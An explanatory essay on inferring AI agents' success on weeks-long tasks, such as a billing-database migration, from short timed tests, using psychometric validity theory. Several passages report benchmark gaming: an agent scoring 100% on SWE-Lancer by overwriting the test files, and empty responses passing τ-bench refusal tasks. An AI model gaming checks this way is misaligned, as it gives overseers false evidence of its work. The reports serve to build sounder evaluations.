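# Predicting AI agents' performance on long tasks from short, time-limited tests

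## The inference from short tests to long tasks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take many actions towards a goal, such as running commands, reading the results, editing files and trying again. Companies now give agents work that would take a person days or weeks, but most tests of agents last minutes or hours. Anyone who relies on these tests has to infer how an agent will perform on long tasks from how it performs on short ones. Schools and employers have long had the same problem when they use an afternoon's exam to predict how a person will do over years. Most of the concepts for handling this problem come from psychological testing.

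Suppose that a company wants an agent to move its billing system to a new database. A skilled engineer would need about four weeks for the job, which has ten stages:

1. list what the old database holds and which programs use it;
2. design the new tables;
3. write the scripts that convert the data;
4. rehearse the conversion on a copy;
5. reconcile the copy with the original, customer by customer;
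6. rewrite the programs that read and write billing data;
7. test those programs together;
8. run the old and new systems side by side;
9. switch over;
10. check the first invoices and retire the old database.

The company has never seen the agent do a long task like this. Its only evidence is a set of one-hour tests, with tasks such as writing a query, repairing a broken conversion script, and finding the records that differ between two tables.

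The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and retries. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so a score describes the model and scaffold together. Each test run also has a budget, which is a limit on clock time, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), steps or money. A short test covers one skill or one stage under a small, fixed budget. A long task is the extended, multi-step work that someone wants to make a claim about.

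Short tests and long tasks differ in more than length. The writer of a short test gives the agent a clean starting point and states what counts as finished. In a long task, such as a multi-stage migration, the agent begins each new stage with whatever it left behind in the previous one, including its mistakes, and part of the job is to find out what counts as finished.

### Why nobody watches the long task

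The obvious remedy is to test the agent on the migration itself, but the first obstacle is cost. Each trial takes weeks of computing and requires engineers to build a realistic copy of the billing system and inspect the result. A single trial also provides little information about the success rate. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error of an estimate from *n* independent trials is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). Reducing it to five percentage points takes 64 trials, or 256 weeks of agent time if the agent works at the engineer's pace of four weeks per migration.

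Running the trials in parallel saves time, but each trial still takes at least as long as the task itself. That may be too long if the company has to decide this month or the developer replaces the model before the trial ends. Real trials can also be dangerous. A botched switch-over on the live system would send wrong invoices to real customers, and no responsible tester would permit a real run of some tasks, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Finally, there may be no reliable way to score the outcome. A rounding error might surface only in the year-end audit, and two competent reviewers can disagree about whether the new tables are well designed.

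People who test humans also face these obstacles. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) writes that testers may have to go without comparing scores with outcomes for reasons such as small samples and unreliable or contaminated outcome measures. In such cases, he advises giving more weight to other evidence, especially evidence that the tests measure the skill in question and that the skill matters for the outcome. He adds that testers must still make a compelling argument for their interpretation of the scores without that comparison.

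Tests of language models rarely use complete tasks either. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems with a scoring rule) from six leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Their example of a complete task is writing a correct database query from a request in ordinary language, which would take a few minutes of the four-week billing migration. The reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the share may have risen since.

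### What validity belongs to

The company could in principle observe whether the migration succeeds. Testers call such an observable outcome a criterion. But nobody can directly observe "skill at data engineering" or "the ability to keep a plan straight over hundreds of steps". In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the term construct for an attribute that a tester postulates in people and assumes their test performance reflects.

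Test scores can predict an outcome without a construct if the correlation between the two is known. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block-test score predicts something he does care about. A company with records of a hundred past migrations by various agents could likewise correlate test scores with outcomes without deciding what the tests measure. But Cronbach and Meehl also point out that practitioners often have to forecast behaviour in new or even unique situations, for which nobody knows the correlation. The forecast then has to rely on a construct, meaning some general attribute that the tests measure. The billing migration is such a situation, and so is nearly every long task that people want to predict from short tests.

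Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score, so a test has no validity of its own. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and Messick attributed validity to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them. Kane (2013) turned this view into a method in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The evaluator writes out the claim as an argument, including every inference and assumption between the test responses and the conclusion, and then judges whether the argument is complete and its assumptions plausible.

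For the company, the same scores can be valid evidence that an agent repairs conversion scripts of this sort within an hour, but poor evidence that it can run the migration. How strong the evidence must be also depends on the decision, since scores good enough for choosing which agent gets a supervised trial may be far too weak for leaving an agent alone with live customer accounts.

Specialists disagree about whether validity should cover both the interpretation and the use of test scores. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the American professional standards for testing, which includes both. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, regards them as two incompatible concerns that are confused when both are called "validity". The disagreement is partly about terminology, and a company planning a migration needs support for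 both the interpretation and the use, whatever it calls them. Cizek's separation is useful here because it allows for a test that measures database skill very well but is still a bad basis for the company's decision.

### Kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows that the tests represent the work or the skills that the long task demands. The company would compare its one-hour tests with the ten stages. If most of the tests involve writing scripts and none involves running two systems side by side, the content evidence is weak even if the scores are high.

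Criterion evidence shows that scores agree with or predict an observed outcome. The company might compare several agents' scores with their results on small two-day migrations. This evidence is direct for two-day migrations, but predicting performance on the four-week migration still requires extrapolation.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is the absence of a relation where the construct gives no reason to expect one, and it is used to rule out rival explanations. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate both with an imaginary "test X", which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. As a bare prediction, this correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation is that it might measure academic ambition instead.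 In the example, test X also correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety interpretation. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and values are negligible, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to maintain.

For language models, the most troublesome rival explanation for agreement between tests is probably general scale. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when factor models explain many benchmark scores by a few hidden "abilities", those abilities often stand in for model size. Two database tests may therefore agree because both measure database skill, or merely because larger models do better on almost everything. This makes agreement weaker evidence that the tests measure the same skill, and it makes discriminant evidence,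 which shows that a test correlates less with tests of other skills, more valuable.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for AI evaluation in which a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measures. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a modest step, but concluding from the same scores that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a very large one.

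The framework classifies claims by whether they are about a criterion or a construct, whether the test measured that same thing, and, if it did not, whether the inference is direct or goes through an intermediate construct. The billing claim is about a criterion that the one-hour tests did not measure. For such claims, Salaudeen and colleagues give priority to criterion evidence. Where neither the outcome nor an accepted substitute for it is available, they allow an indirect inference through a construct, from scores to skill and then from skill to outcome. This inference requires some account of how constructs relate to one another and to observable results, and they concede that no explicit account of this kind exists for AI systems. A forecast that relies on an agent's "skill" therefore has less theoretical support than a forecast about a person.

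Many benchmark papers do not provide the evidence needed for this inference. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and that 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who classified the same papers agreed only moderately.

### From a test run to a decision

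Kane's method is easiest to apply when the whole argument is laid out as a chain. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing in simulated and clinical settings, traces his chain from an observed performance to a score, to performance in the test setting generally, to performance in real life, and on to a decision. With the skill named explicitly, the chain for an agent is:

performance → score → skill → success on the long task → decision

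A score can misrepresent the agent's performance. An automatic checker may fail an agent that finds the right total but writes it to the wrong file, or pass a script that happens to work on the three sample records but would corrupt a fourth. Bean and colleagues report that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching of answers, and that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Errors in the answer key, which Kearns lists among the common defects of benchmarks, also distort scores.

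*Score to skill.* Messick names two threats to this inference. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct. For example, no one-hour test requires an agent to remember in week three why it rejected a table design in week one. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which can make a test too hard or too easy for some test takers. If the test questions were in the model's training data, its score is too high. Kearns cites several studies in which trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on the claim, though. An agent's trouble with a strict output format distorts a measure of database skill alone, but it is relevant to the forecast if the billing system requires the same format. Messick makes a parallel point about reading ability in tests of subject knowledge.

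*Skill to success on the long task.* An agent that has every skill the tests cover may still fail at the migration, because it must also carry decisions from stage to stage, notice an early error before it spreads, and ask the finance department what an undocumented field means. This is usually the largest step in the inference, and most of the technical methods address it. One of them is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

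*Success to decision.* Even with a correct forecast, the decision to use an agent depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success, success saves $40,000, and a failure that the company can roll back costs $20,000. The expected gain is 0.9 × 40,000 − 0.1 × 20,000, or $34,000. If the failure can't be rolled back and costs $2 million, the same forecast gives an expected loss of $164,000. Salaudeen and colleagues advise decision-makers to set their risk tolerance beforehand and to demand more evidence where the possible harm is greater, because the same claim can justify "go" in one setting and "no go" in another.

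Some steps in such a chain can have much better support than others. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* examines a checklist for rating how people set up and dock a surgical robot. The scoring had good support because the checklist used clear yes-or-no items with written definitions. The step to real practice had partial support, from testing on a working robot and modest agreement with an established measure of technical skill. The step to decisions was the least developed, and the evidence justified using the checklist for feedback during training but not yet for accrediting anyone.

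A failed forecast does not by itself show which step of the inference was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl observe that any step may be at fault. If an agent with excellent test scores ruins a migration, the scoring may have been too lenient, the questions may have been familiar to the agent, or its skill may have been real but not enough for the migration. Distinguishing these cases requires separate evidence for each step.

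### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim "the agent did well on the tests, so it should manage the migration" can mean several things, and people often switch between these meanings.

The weakest claim is that agent A is better than agent B. It requires only that the short tests rank the agents in the same order as the long task would. An error that affects all agents equally doesn't change the order, so the ranking may well hold even if the tests are too easy for everyone. An error that favours one agent can change it, for instance if A's developer trained on similar questions, or if B is slower in the first hour but steadier over four weeks. The natural way to test the claim is to compare how a number of agents rank on the short tests and on long tasks they have actually attempted.

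Predicting that agent A will succeed in *x*% of attempts requires more evidence than predicting how the agents will rank, because a ranking contains no success rates. Three agents that pass 90%, 80% and 70% of the one-hour tests might succeed at the migration 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, or 60%, 30% and 5%. The ranking is the same in both cases, but in the second even the best agent fails too often to be trusted with a company's billing system unsupervised. To tell which rates are more likely, the forecaster needs observed results on long tasks that show how test scores relate to success rates. The forecaster must also specify whether the percentage covers repeated attempts at this company's migration or single attempts at many companies' migrations, some of them much messier.

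It is easier to show that an agent can do the task than that it cannot. One genuine, properly scored success shows that the agent can do it, at least sometimes and under those conditions. A failure shows much less, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or another attempt might have succeeded. Saying that the agent cannot do the task therefore means that nobody could get it to succeed within stated limits, and supporting that claim requires evidence that the testers tried hard enough. Short tests provide such support mainly when they cover stages that the task requires. If an agent keeps failing to reconcile two small tables, even with generous limits and good tools, there is reason to doubt that it could reconcile a whole billing system. If it passes a test of every stage, the company still does not know whether it can do all ten stages in a row.

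## Choosing short tests that represent the long task

Gathering content evidence starts with analysing the work, before choosing any tests. Personnel psychologists have an established order for building a hiring test. They analyse the job, list its tasks and the skills each task needs, weight these by importance and frequency, draw tests from the weighted list, ask experts whether the tests match the job, and record what the tests leave out. A company that starts from the tests it already has will nearly always find some reason to call them relevant.

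### From the work to a weighted list

The first step is job analysis, which the US Office of Personnel Management describes for federal agencies in its *Assessment Decision Guide*. The analyst asks people with direct, up-to-date experience of the job to rate how important its tasks and the required competencies are. Sometimes these people also describe critical incidents, which are examples of particularly good or bad work. The agency then documents which competencies each task requires and which tests measure them, so that an outsider can check why each test was included.

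For the billing migration, the experts would be engineers who have moved billing systems before. They might break stage 5, reconciling the copy with the original, into matching customers across the two databases, comparing balances, and separating harmless differences from real errors. Comparing balances takes some skill with queries and knowledge of how each database rounds money. A critical incident might be the night when the old and new systems, running side by side, both sent out the same invoices. That incident adds an item that would be missing from a description of the ten stages.

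A simple way to weight the list is to have the experts rate each activity from 1 to 5 for importance and for frequency, multiply the two ratings, and share out the tests in proportion to the products. With invented ratings and room for twenty tests, the company might get this:

| Work activity | Importance | Frequency | Product | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check migrated records against the source | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
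| Write and run conversion scripts | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Rewrite programs that use billing data | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Diagnose failed runs | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Design the new tables | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Decide whether to switch over or roll back | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The last row shows where a method made for jobs fits a long task badly. An employee's performance averages over many days, so a rare activity needs few tests. In a single migration, one wrong decision at the switch-over can spoil three weeks of good work, and one test in twenty provides almost no information about how well the agent makes that decision. The company should set a minimum number of tests for such activities, however small the product, and report their results separately.

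A company without migration experts can start from a general list of work activities. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) derives one from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Hua, Na and colleagues started with 18,796 task statements and kept 12,464 from occupations that require medium to extensive preparation. An algorithm grouped 8,372 of these into 108 clusters, which human reviewers reduced to 18 activities, including design, troubleshooting, inspection, record-keeping and coordination. Two independent reviewers matched all 18 labels correctly once they had the definitions, although the boundary between record-keeping and carrying out a procedure was weak.

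The company's existing one-hour tests (writing a query, repairing a script, finding records that differ) cover perhaps three of the activities on this list. None of them involves design, which stage 2 requires, or coordination, which the agent needs for its questions to the finance department. The list can't replace the experts' ratings, because a high count of task statements doesn't mean that people spend much time on an activity. "Analysis" has the most statements, 1,732, but Hua and colleagues don't apply labour-market weights to the counts.

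### Drawing tests from the list

The company has allotted four tests to conversion scripts and now has to choose the scripts. For a representative sample, it needs a defined pool, such as all the conversions from several past migrations. It can group these by table size, field type and number of data errors, then draw at random from each group.

Few benchmark developers sample tasks at random. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review used some random sampling, including 7.0% that used nothing else. Developers relied entirely on easily obtained data for 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly on it for another 27.0%. They reused items from older benchmarks in 42.6%.

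Test items that are easy to obtain can differ systematically from the real work. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on them does not predict how it would do with larger numbers. Tables in database tutorials also tend to be small and clean, with column names that describe their contents, whereas a twenty-year-old billing system may have duplicate customers and a column named "flag2".

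Bean and colleagues point out that a smaller, better-sampled set of tests can have higher construct validity than a larger one and use less computing, so the company need not write hundreds of tests. They also recommend adding variations known to trouble language models, such as the same request in different words, and scoring the parts of a composite skill separately. With a single combined score, an agent that compares balances well but matches customers badly would get the same middling score as one with the opposite fault.

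### Signs and samples

The tests on such a list can be of two kinds. In *Signs, Samples, and Criteria* (1968), the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished tests that are signs of an underlying disposition from tests that are samples of the behaviour the employer wants to predict. A logic puzzle is a sign, because the tester takes the score as evidence of general reasoning ability and expects that ability to help with the migration. A broken conversion script from a real migration is a sample, because repairing it is part of the work. Wernimont and Campbell preferred samples, reasoning that people tend to behave consistently in similar circumstances.

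Different kinds of tests need different evidence. For a test that mimics the tasks of a job, OPM suggests showing that its content matches the job analysis. For a personality test meant to predict success in customer service, it suggests showing that scores are related to later performance.

Samples require less theory, but they are tied to their setting. If the company chooses a different database next year, its script-repair tests will become less useful, while the logic puzzle will be as useful as before. Signs are easier to reuse and can be applied to work that nobody has done yet. But the whole forecast then depends on the link between an ability and an outcome, and as Salaudeen and colleagues conceded, nobody has an explicit account of such links for AI systems.

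The same test can be a sample of one thing and a sign of another. For example, finding the records that differ between two tables is a sample of stage 5, but it is only a sign of performance on the whole migration, because no one-hour test is a representative sample of four weeks' work.

### Putting the match to a panel

The company's own staff are poor judges of whether their tests match the work, since they chose them. Lawshe (1975), in *A Quantitative Approach to Content Validity*, proposed putting the question to a panel of people who know the job. Each panellist marks the skill or knowledge that a test item measures as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio for the item is then

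CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of panellists and n_e the number who answer "essential". The ratio is −1 if nobody does, 0 if exactly half do, and 1 if everyone does.

Suppose ten engineers rate the billing tests. Nine call "check migrated records against the source" essential, which gives a ratio of (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. Six say the same of "write queries from memory", which gives (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2. Lawshe's published minimum for ten judges is 0.62, so the company keeps the first test and drops the second. Eight votes would give only 0.6, so a test needs at least nine.

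The minimum guards against agreement by chance. If all ten engineers answered by coin toss, nine or more would say "essential" about 1% of the time, eight or more about 5.5%, and six or more about 38%. A majority of six is therefore weak evidence that most migration engineers would agree. The four dissenters also have a good argument, because an agent with access to the manual doesn't need to remember the syntax.

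The ratio is calculated for each test separately, so a panel could give all twenty tests a perfect 1.0 without anyone noticing that none of them covers the switch-over. The engineers therefore also need to ask what the migration requires that none of the tests covers. An essential test may also be uninformative, either because every agent passes it or because the one-hour version is so much easier than the real task that a pass means little.

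### Observable work and broad traits

US employers use content evidence to defend their tests in legal disputes, so regulators have set limits on it. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, allow an employer to support a test with content evidence to the extent that the test is "a representative sample of the content of the job" (section 1607.14(C)). The employer has to analyse the important work behaviours and show that the behaviour in the test, or its product, closely resembles what the job involves.

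A test of a skill can also qualify if the employer defines the skill by observable aspects of the work and shows that important parts of the job require it. Tests that depend on inferences about mental processes, such as tests of intelligence, common sense, judgment or leadership, do not qualify on content evidence alone. The less a test resembles the work in content, setting and product, the more the employer needs other kinds of evidence. The employer also needs more evidence to use the scores to rank people.

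An employer who wants to measure a trait has to validate the construct. The *Uniform Guidelines* describe this as "an extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies, some of which compare scores with job performance.

These rules protect job applicants and have never applied to software. Their legal standing is in doubt. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent for final review a rule that would withdraw their interpretive parts. The reasoning about measurement does not depend on whether those parts are withdrawn. Experts can see whether a test task resembles a work task, but not whether a puzzle and a migration draw on the same mental process.

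"Planning" and "persistence" are common labels for what agents need on long tasks. Neither is among the traits that the guidelines name, but a planning score from block-moving puzzles would still not meet their standard, because it relies on inferring that the puzzles and the work share a process. The company can redefine planning as something observable. For example, it could give the agent the inventory from stage 1 and ask for a migration order in which no program ever loses its data source. Engineers can inspect that plan and judge whether the migration needs one.

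Persistence is harder to redefine this way. The migration requires the agent to change the script and rerun the rehearsal after three failures, which looks like persistence. But if the rehearsal failed because an administrator withdrew the agent's access, repeatedly retrying is a fault. A test of persistence therefore needs some cases in which the agent should carry on and others in which it should stop and report. Even then, the company observes only one hour of persistence, which may be a poor predictor of the agent's persistence in the fourth week.

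### Skills that appear only over long stretches

Work analysis can miss skills that agents lack, because experts list what people find difficult or what distinguishes good engineers from bad ones. No engineer would think to list remembering on Thursday what they decided on Monday, since every engineer can do it well enough. The company should therefore also ask people who have watched agents fail at extended work. Three of the skills they are likely to add are hard to test in an hour.

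Keeping track of state is the most obvious demand of a long task that a short test can miss. In week three of a database migration, the agent has to know which customers it converted before it changed the rounding rule. In a one-hour test, everything relevant usually still fits in the text that the model can consider at once. The company can come closer to the long task by giving the agent a half-migrated database and two weeks of notes and asking it to continue. This tests whether the agent can use a record of earlier work, but not whether it would have kept a usable record itself.

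It is also hard to test in a short run whether an agent notices its own old errors. The tester can plant a mistake in the output of stage 3 and start the agent at stage 6, but the agent did not make that mistake. An agent that misread a field in the first week may keep misreading it, and so see nothing wrong with its earlier output. A closer imitation would give the agent flawed output from its own earlier test runs, with the notes it wrote at the time.

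Knowing when to stop is difficult to test because whoever writes a short test normally states what counts as finished. Some tests include tasks in which the agent should change nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service, includes requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks, because the scoring only required the database to stay unchanged. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks and outperformed an agent built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The billing company could avoid this flaw by pairing each case in which the agent should stop with a similar one in which it should continue, and giving credit only when the agent gets both right.

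### Whether a pass requires the skill

A panel of experts who read only the task descriptions would miss the kind of problem the τ-bench result points to. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test: task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and outcome validity, which means that a positive score indicates success. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into practical checks, which include keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, running a reference solution to show that the task is solvable, and investigating odd patterns, such as agents failing easy tasks while passing hard ones.

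They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the files that contained the tests. Errors can also lower scores. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer's graphical interface, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. These findings are from 2025, and developers have since revised some of the benchmarks, but they are still a reason to run the checks on any test set before asking how well it represents the work.

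Hua and colleagues audited tasks much closer to the billing migration. They examined all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. These tasks require agents to connect cloud and business services. For each task, they read the test code to see whether it compared the agent's output with the source data. The tests did so fully in 12 tasks, partly in 10, and not at all in 3. In the 13 tasks with partial or no comparison, an agent could alter data that it should have preserved and still pass every test.

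One of these tasks tells the agent to write a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. Hua and colleagues wrote three bad scripts for it. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. Adding one check that compared the uploaded rows with the file caught all three, and the correct solution still passed. In another task, a script passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the ticketing system and reported that it had archived no tickets.

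The audit is limited because its verdicts on 23 of the 25 tasks come from reading the code, and the two initial coders disagreed on four tasks before they settled on definitions. It also shows what corrupted data the tests would accept, but doesn't measure how often agents corrupt data. Still, 11 of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks produced collections of many records, while most of the fully checked tasks produced a single record or value. A migration produces millions of records, and nine of the ten engineers called "check migrated records against the source" essential. A company that borrowed these tests because they look realistic could end up with no evidence about that activity.

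### Recording what the tests leave out

Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record to make such omissions visible. It has four fields: the work activity the test represents, the setting, the product the work must leave for the next person or system, and the part of that product the score covers. Comparing the last two fields shows which parts of the product the score leaves out.

In the company's test of finding the records that differ between two tables, the activity is inspection and the setting is two clean tables with documented fields. The product is a list of every affected customer with the cause of the difference, which someone will use to correct the data. If the scoring script only checks the number of customers on the list, an agent can pass with the wrong customers and no causes.

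How the company should handle an unchecked requirement depends on where the requirement comes from. If it appears in the task instructions or the benchmark's own claims, Hua and colleagues call the missing check an evaluation gap, and the developer should add the check or narrow the claim. The missing causes are such a gap. If the requirement comes only from the wider workflow, it is a scope boundary. For example, the finance department's approval of the corrected balances was never part of the test, so the score is still sound for what the test covers but is no evidence that the agent can obtain that approval. The company's record should also list activities that no test covers, such as running two systems side by side, and the long-stretch skills for which it has only substitutes.

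Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, goes further and tries to combine the defects into one number. The model has three factors between 0 and 1. V₁ describes how well the tasks match the intended skill, V₂ how well simulated users or environments match real ones, and V₃ how well the grading agrees with an independent standard. The validity of the whole is then at most their product:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

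With losses of 30%, 20% and 25%, the bound is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. The formula usefully shows how three moderate defects can add up to a serious one. But Caban presents it as a heuristic, not a proved theorem, and it assumes that the three kinds of failure are independent. This assumption matters a great deal if the factors represent shares of sound test runs. The share of runs free of all three defects would be 70% if the defects overlapped as much as possible, but only 25% if they never occurred in the same run.

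The inputs are also uncertain. Caban could not compute an overall score for any of the benchmarks examined, mostly because benchmarks scored by a fixed rule have no second rater whose agreement could be measured. The paper's V₁ of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks actually comes from the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that 6% of the retail tasks were unsolvable, which would give 0.94 by the same method. A company would learn more from a list of the separate defects than from an overall score, since each defect needs a different fix.

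### Murphy's objection

In a 2009 article, *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things, but Validity Isn't One of Them*, the psychologist Kevin Murphy disputed the assumption behind all this effort, that a closer match between tests and work makes for better forecasts. He granted that matching helps make tests transparent, acceptable to applicants and defensible in court, but he found little empirical support for the idea that it makes scores predict job performance better. He argued that it often can't, because scores on different ability tests correlate positively. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, including tests unrelated to the job. The figures that OPM reproduces fit this view, since general cognitive ability tests have a correlation of 0.51 with job performance, nearly as high as the 0.54 for work samples.

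When skills are correlated, tests of the wrong skills can still predict performance on a long task. Suppose that agents differ in ten skills, that every pair of skills has the same correlation ρ, and that success on the task depends equally on the first five. Without measurement error, a set of tests covering those five skills equally would correlate perfectly with the ability the task needs. A set covering only the other five would have a correlation of 5ρ/(1 + 4ρ), which is 0.68 for ρ = 0.3, 0.88 for ρ = 0.6, and 0.95 for ρ = 0.8. If general scale drives most benchmark scores, as Kearns's results suggest, then ρ is probably high for language models, and a badly matched set of tests might rank a varied group of agents almost as well as a carefully matched one.

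Several psychologists replied in the same journal, including Thornton in *Evidence of Content Matching Is Evidence of Validity*. One reply is that validity concerns how scores are interpreted as well as how they correlate with an outcome, so a good sample of reconciliation tasks directly supports the claim that an agent can reconcile two billing tables. This is correct, but it does not help forecast the agent's performance on the migration.

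A better reply for agents is that a correlation, like a ranking, reflects only differences between agents, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share. Murphy's argument is therefore strongest for the claim that agent A is better than agent B, and much weaker for the claim that A will succeed.

The positive correlations also depend on which test takers are measured, and they can change. A developer who trains a model heavily on one kind of problem may raise its score on those problems without raising its other scores. And if the company has already narrowed its choice to a few agents of similar general ability, specific skills account for more of the differences between them. In both cases the content of the tests matters more than Murphy's argument implies.

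None of these replies shows that matched tests predict success on long tasks. The company can test this on a small scale by adding a few tests that its engineers consider irrelevant and giving the whole set to several agents that have also attempted small two-day migrations. If the irrelevant tests predict the migration results just as well, the matched ones are probably measuring general ability, and their resemblance to the work has not improved the forecast.

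## Setting the time limit and other test conditions

After choosing its tests, the company has to decide how long the agent may work on each one, which scaffold it runs in, and what to do with runs that are unfinished when time runs out. These choices can change a score by ten points or more and reverse the ranking of two agents.

### What a limit does to a score

Psychologists distinguish speeded tests from power tests. In a pure speeded test, the items are so easy that anyone could answer them all correctly with enough time, so the score depends only on how many items a person reaches. In a pure power test, time is ample and the items are hard, so the score depends on which items the person can solve. Most timed tests mix the two, and a time limit that is ample for one agent can be tight for another.

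For an agent, the mixture can be written as

p(T) = p∞ × F(T)

where p(T) is the success rate under a limit T, p∞ is the share of tasks the agent would solve with no limit, and F(T) is the share of those that it solves within T. Suppose that agent A would eventually solve 90% of the billing tests but finishes only 60% of those within an hour, while agent B would solve 70% and finishes 95% of those. At one hour A scores 54% and B scores 66.5%. At four hours, if A finishes 95% of what it can solve and B finishes everything, A scores 85.5% and B 70%. The formula assumes that agents work the same way whatever the limit. An agent that knows it has ten minutes may skip its checks, which changes what it can solve as well as how fast.

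The number of runs that hit the limit helps to separate the two factors. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings by email, with limits of 5 to 20 minutes. It also varied how long GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reasoned before it acted. Raising this setting from low to medium increased the model's score from 50.4% to 52.6%, but raising it to high reduced the score to 45.0%. Seven tasks ran out of time at medium, compared with 15 at high. The extra reasoning may well have improved the model's decisions, but it left less time to carry them out.

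The score also depends on how the tester treats unfinished runs. Ding and colleagues grade whatever the agent has produced when time runs out. Other testers either leave unfinished runs out of the average and report how often they occur, or count them as zero. Suppose six of ten runs finish with a score of 0.8, and four run out of time with work worth 0.3. The average is 0.60 if the tester grades partial work, 0.80 if they leave out the unfinished runs, and 0.48 if they count those runs as zero.

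### Clock time, tokens, steps and money

A tester can limit a run in several units, and each one brings in something besides skill.

| Limit on | What else affects the score | Agents it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Speed of the servers and tools, waiting in queues | Fast models on lightly loaded servers |
| Tokens | How much the model writes, and how it splits text into tokens | Agents with brief reasoning |
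| Steps | How much work fits into one step | Agents that write one long script instead of many short commands |
| Money | The provider's prices on the day | Agents built on cheap models |

Clock time and token counts can rank the same two setups in opposite orders. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three models working alone with the same models in three scaffolds. On AIME mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B produced 24.6% fewer output tokens in the OpenCode scaffold than alone, but took 49.6% longer. On a set of science questions, Gemma produced more tokens in the ZeroClaw scaffold than alone, but finished sooner. These times include waiting for the server and running tools, so an agent could take longer when the server is busy without being any less able.

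A step limit does not count thinking time. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the agent needed and squaring the result, with a cap slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, however long it thinks between moves.

If money is limited, a weaker agent may be the better choice. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% at an average of $1.29 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.2% at $0.63. A user could make two attempts with GPT-5.5 for the price of one with Opus, which would help if the user could tell which result was better.

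### When speed belongs to the claim

Whether speed distorts a score depends on what the score is meant to show. Messick made the same argument about reading ability in tests of subject knowledge. In the billing migration, speed matters at the switch-over. If the company can take billing offline from midnight to six on a Sunday, an agent that needs nine hours has failed even if every record is correct. A test of this stage needs a limit on clock time, and the company should run it on the servers it will use for the real migration.

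In a four-week database migration, the company doesn't care whether the agent spends twenty minutes or two hours designing the new tables, so a tight limit on the test would unnecessarily penalise a slow, careful agent. A sensible starting point is to allow the same multiple of an engineer's time in the test as in the project. If the company can wait eight weeks for a migration that would take an engineer four, the limit for a task that would take an engineer one hour is two hours.

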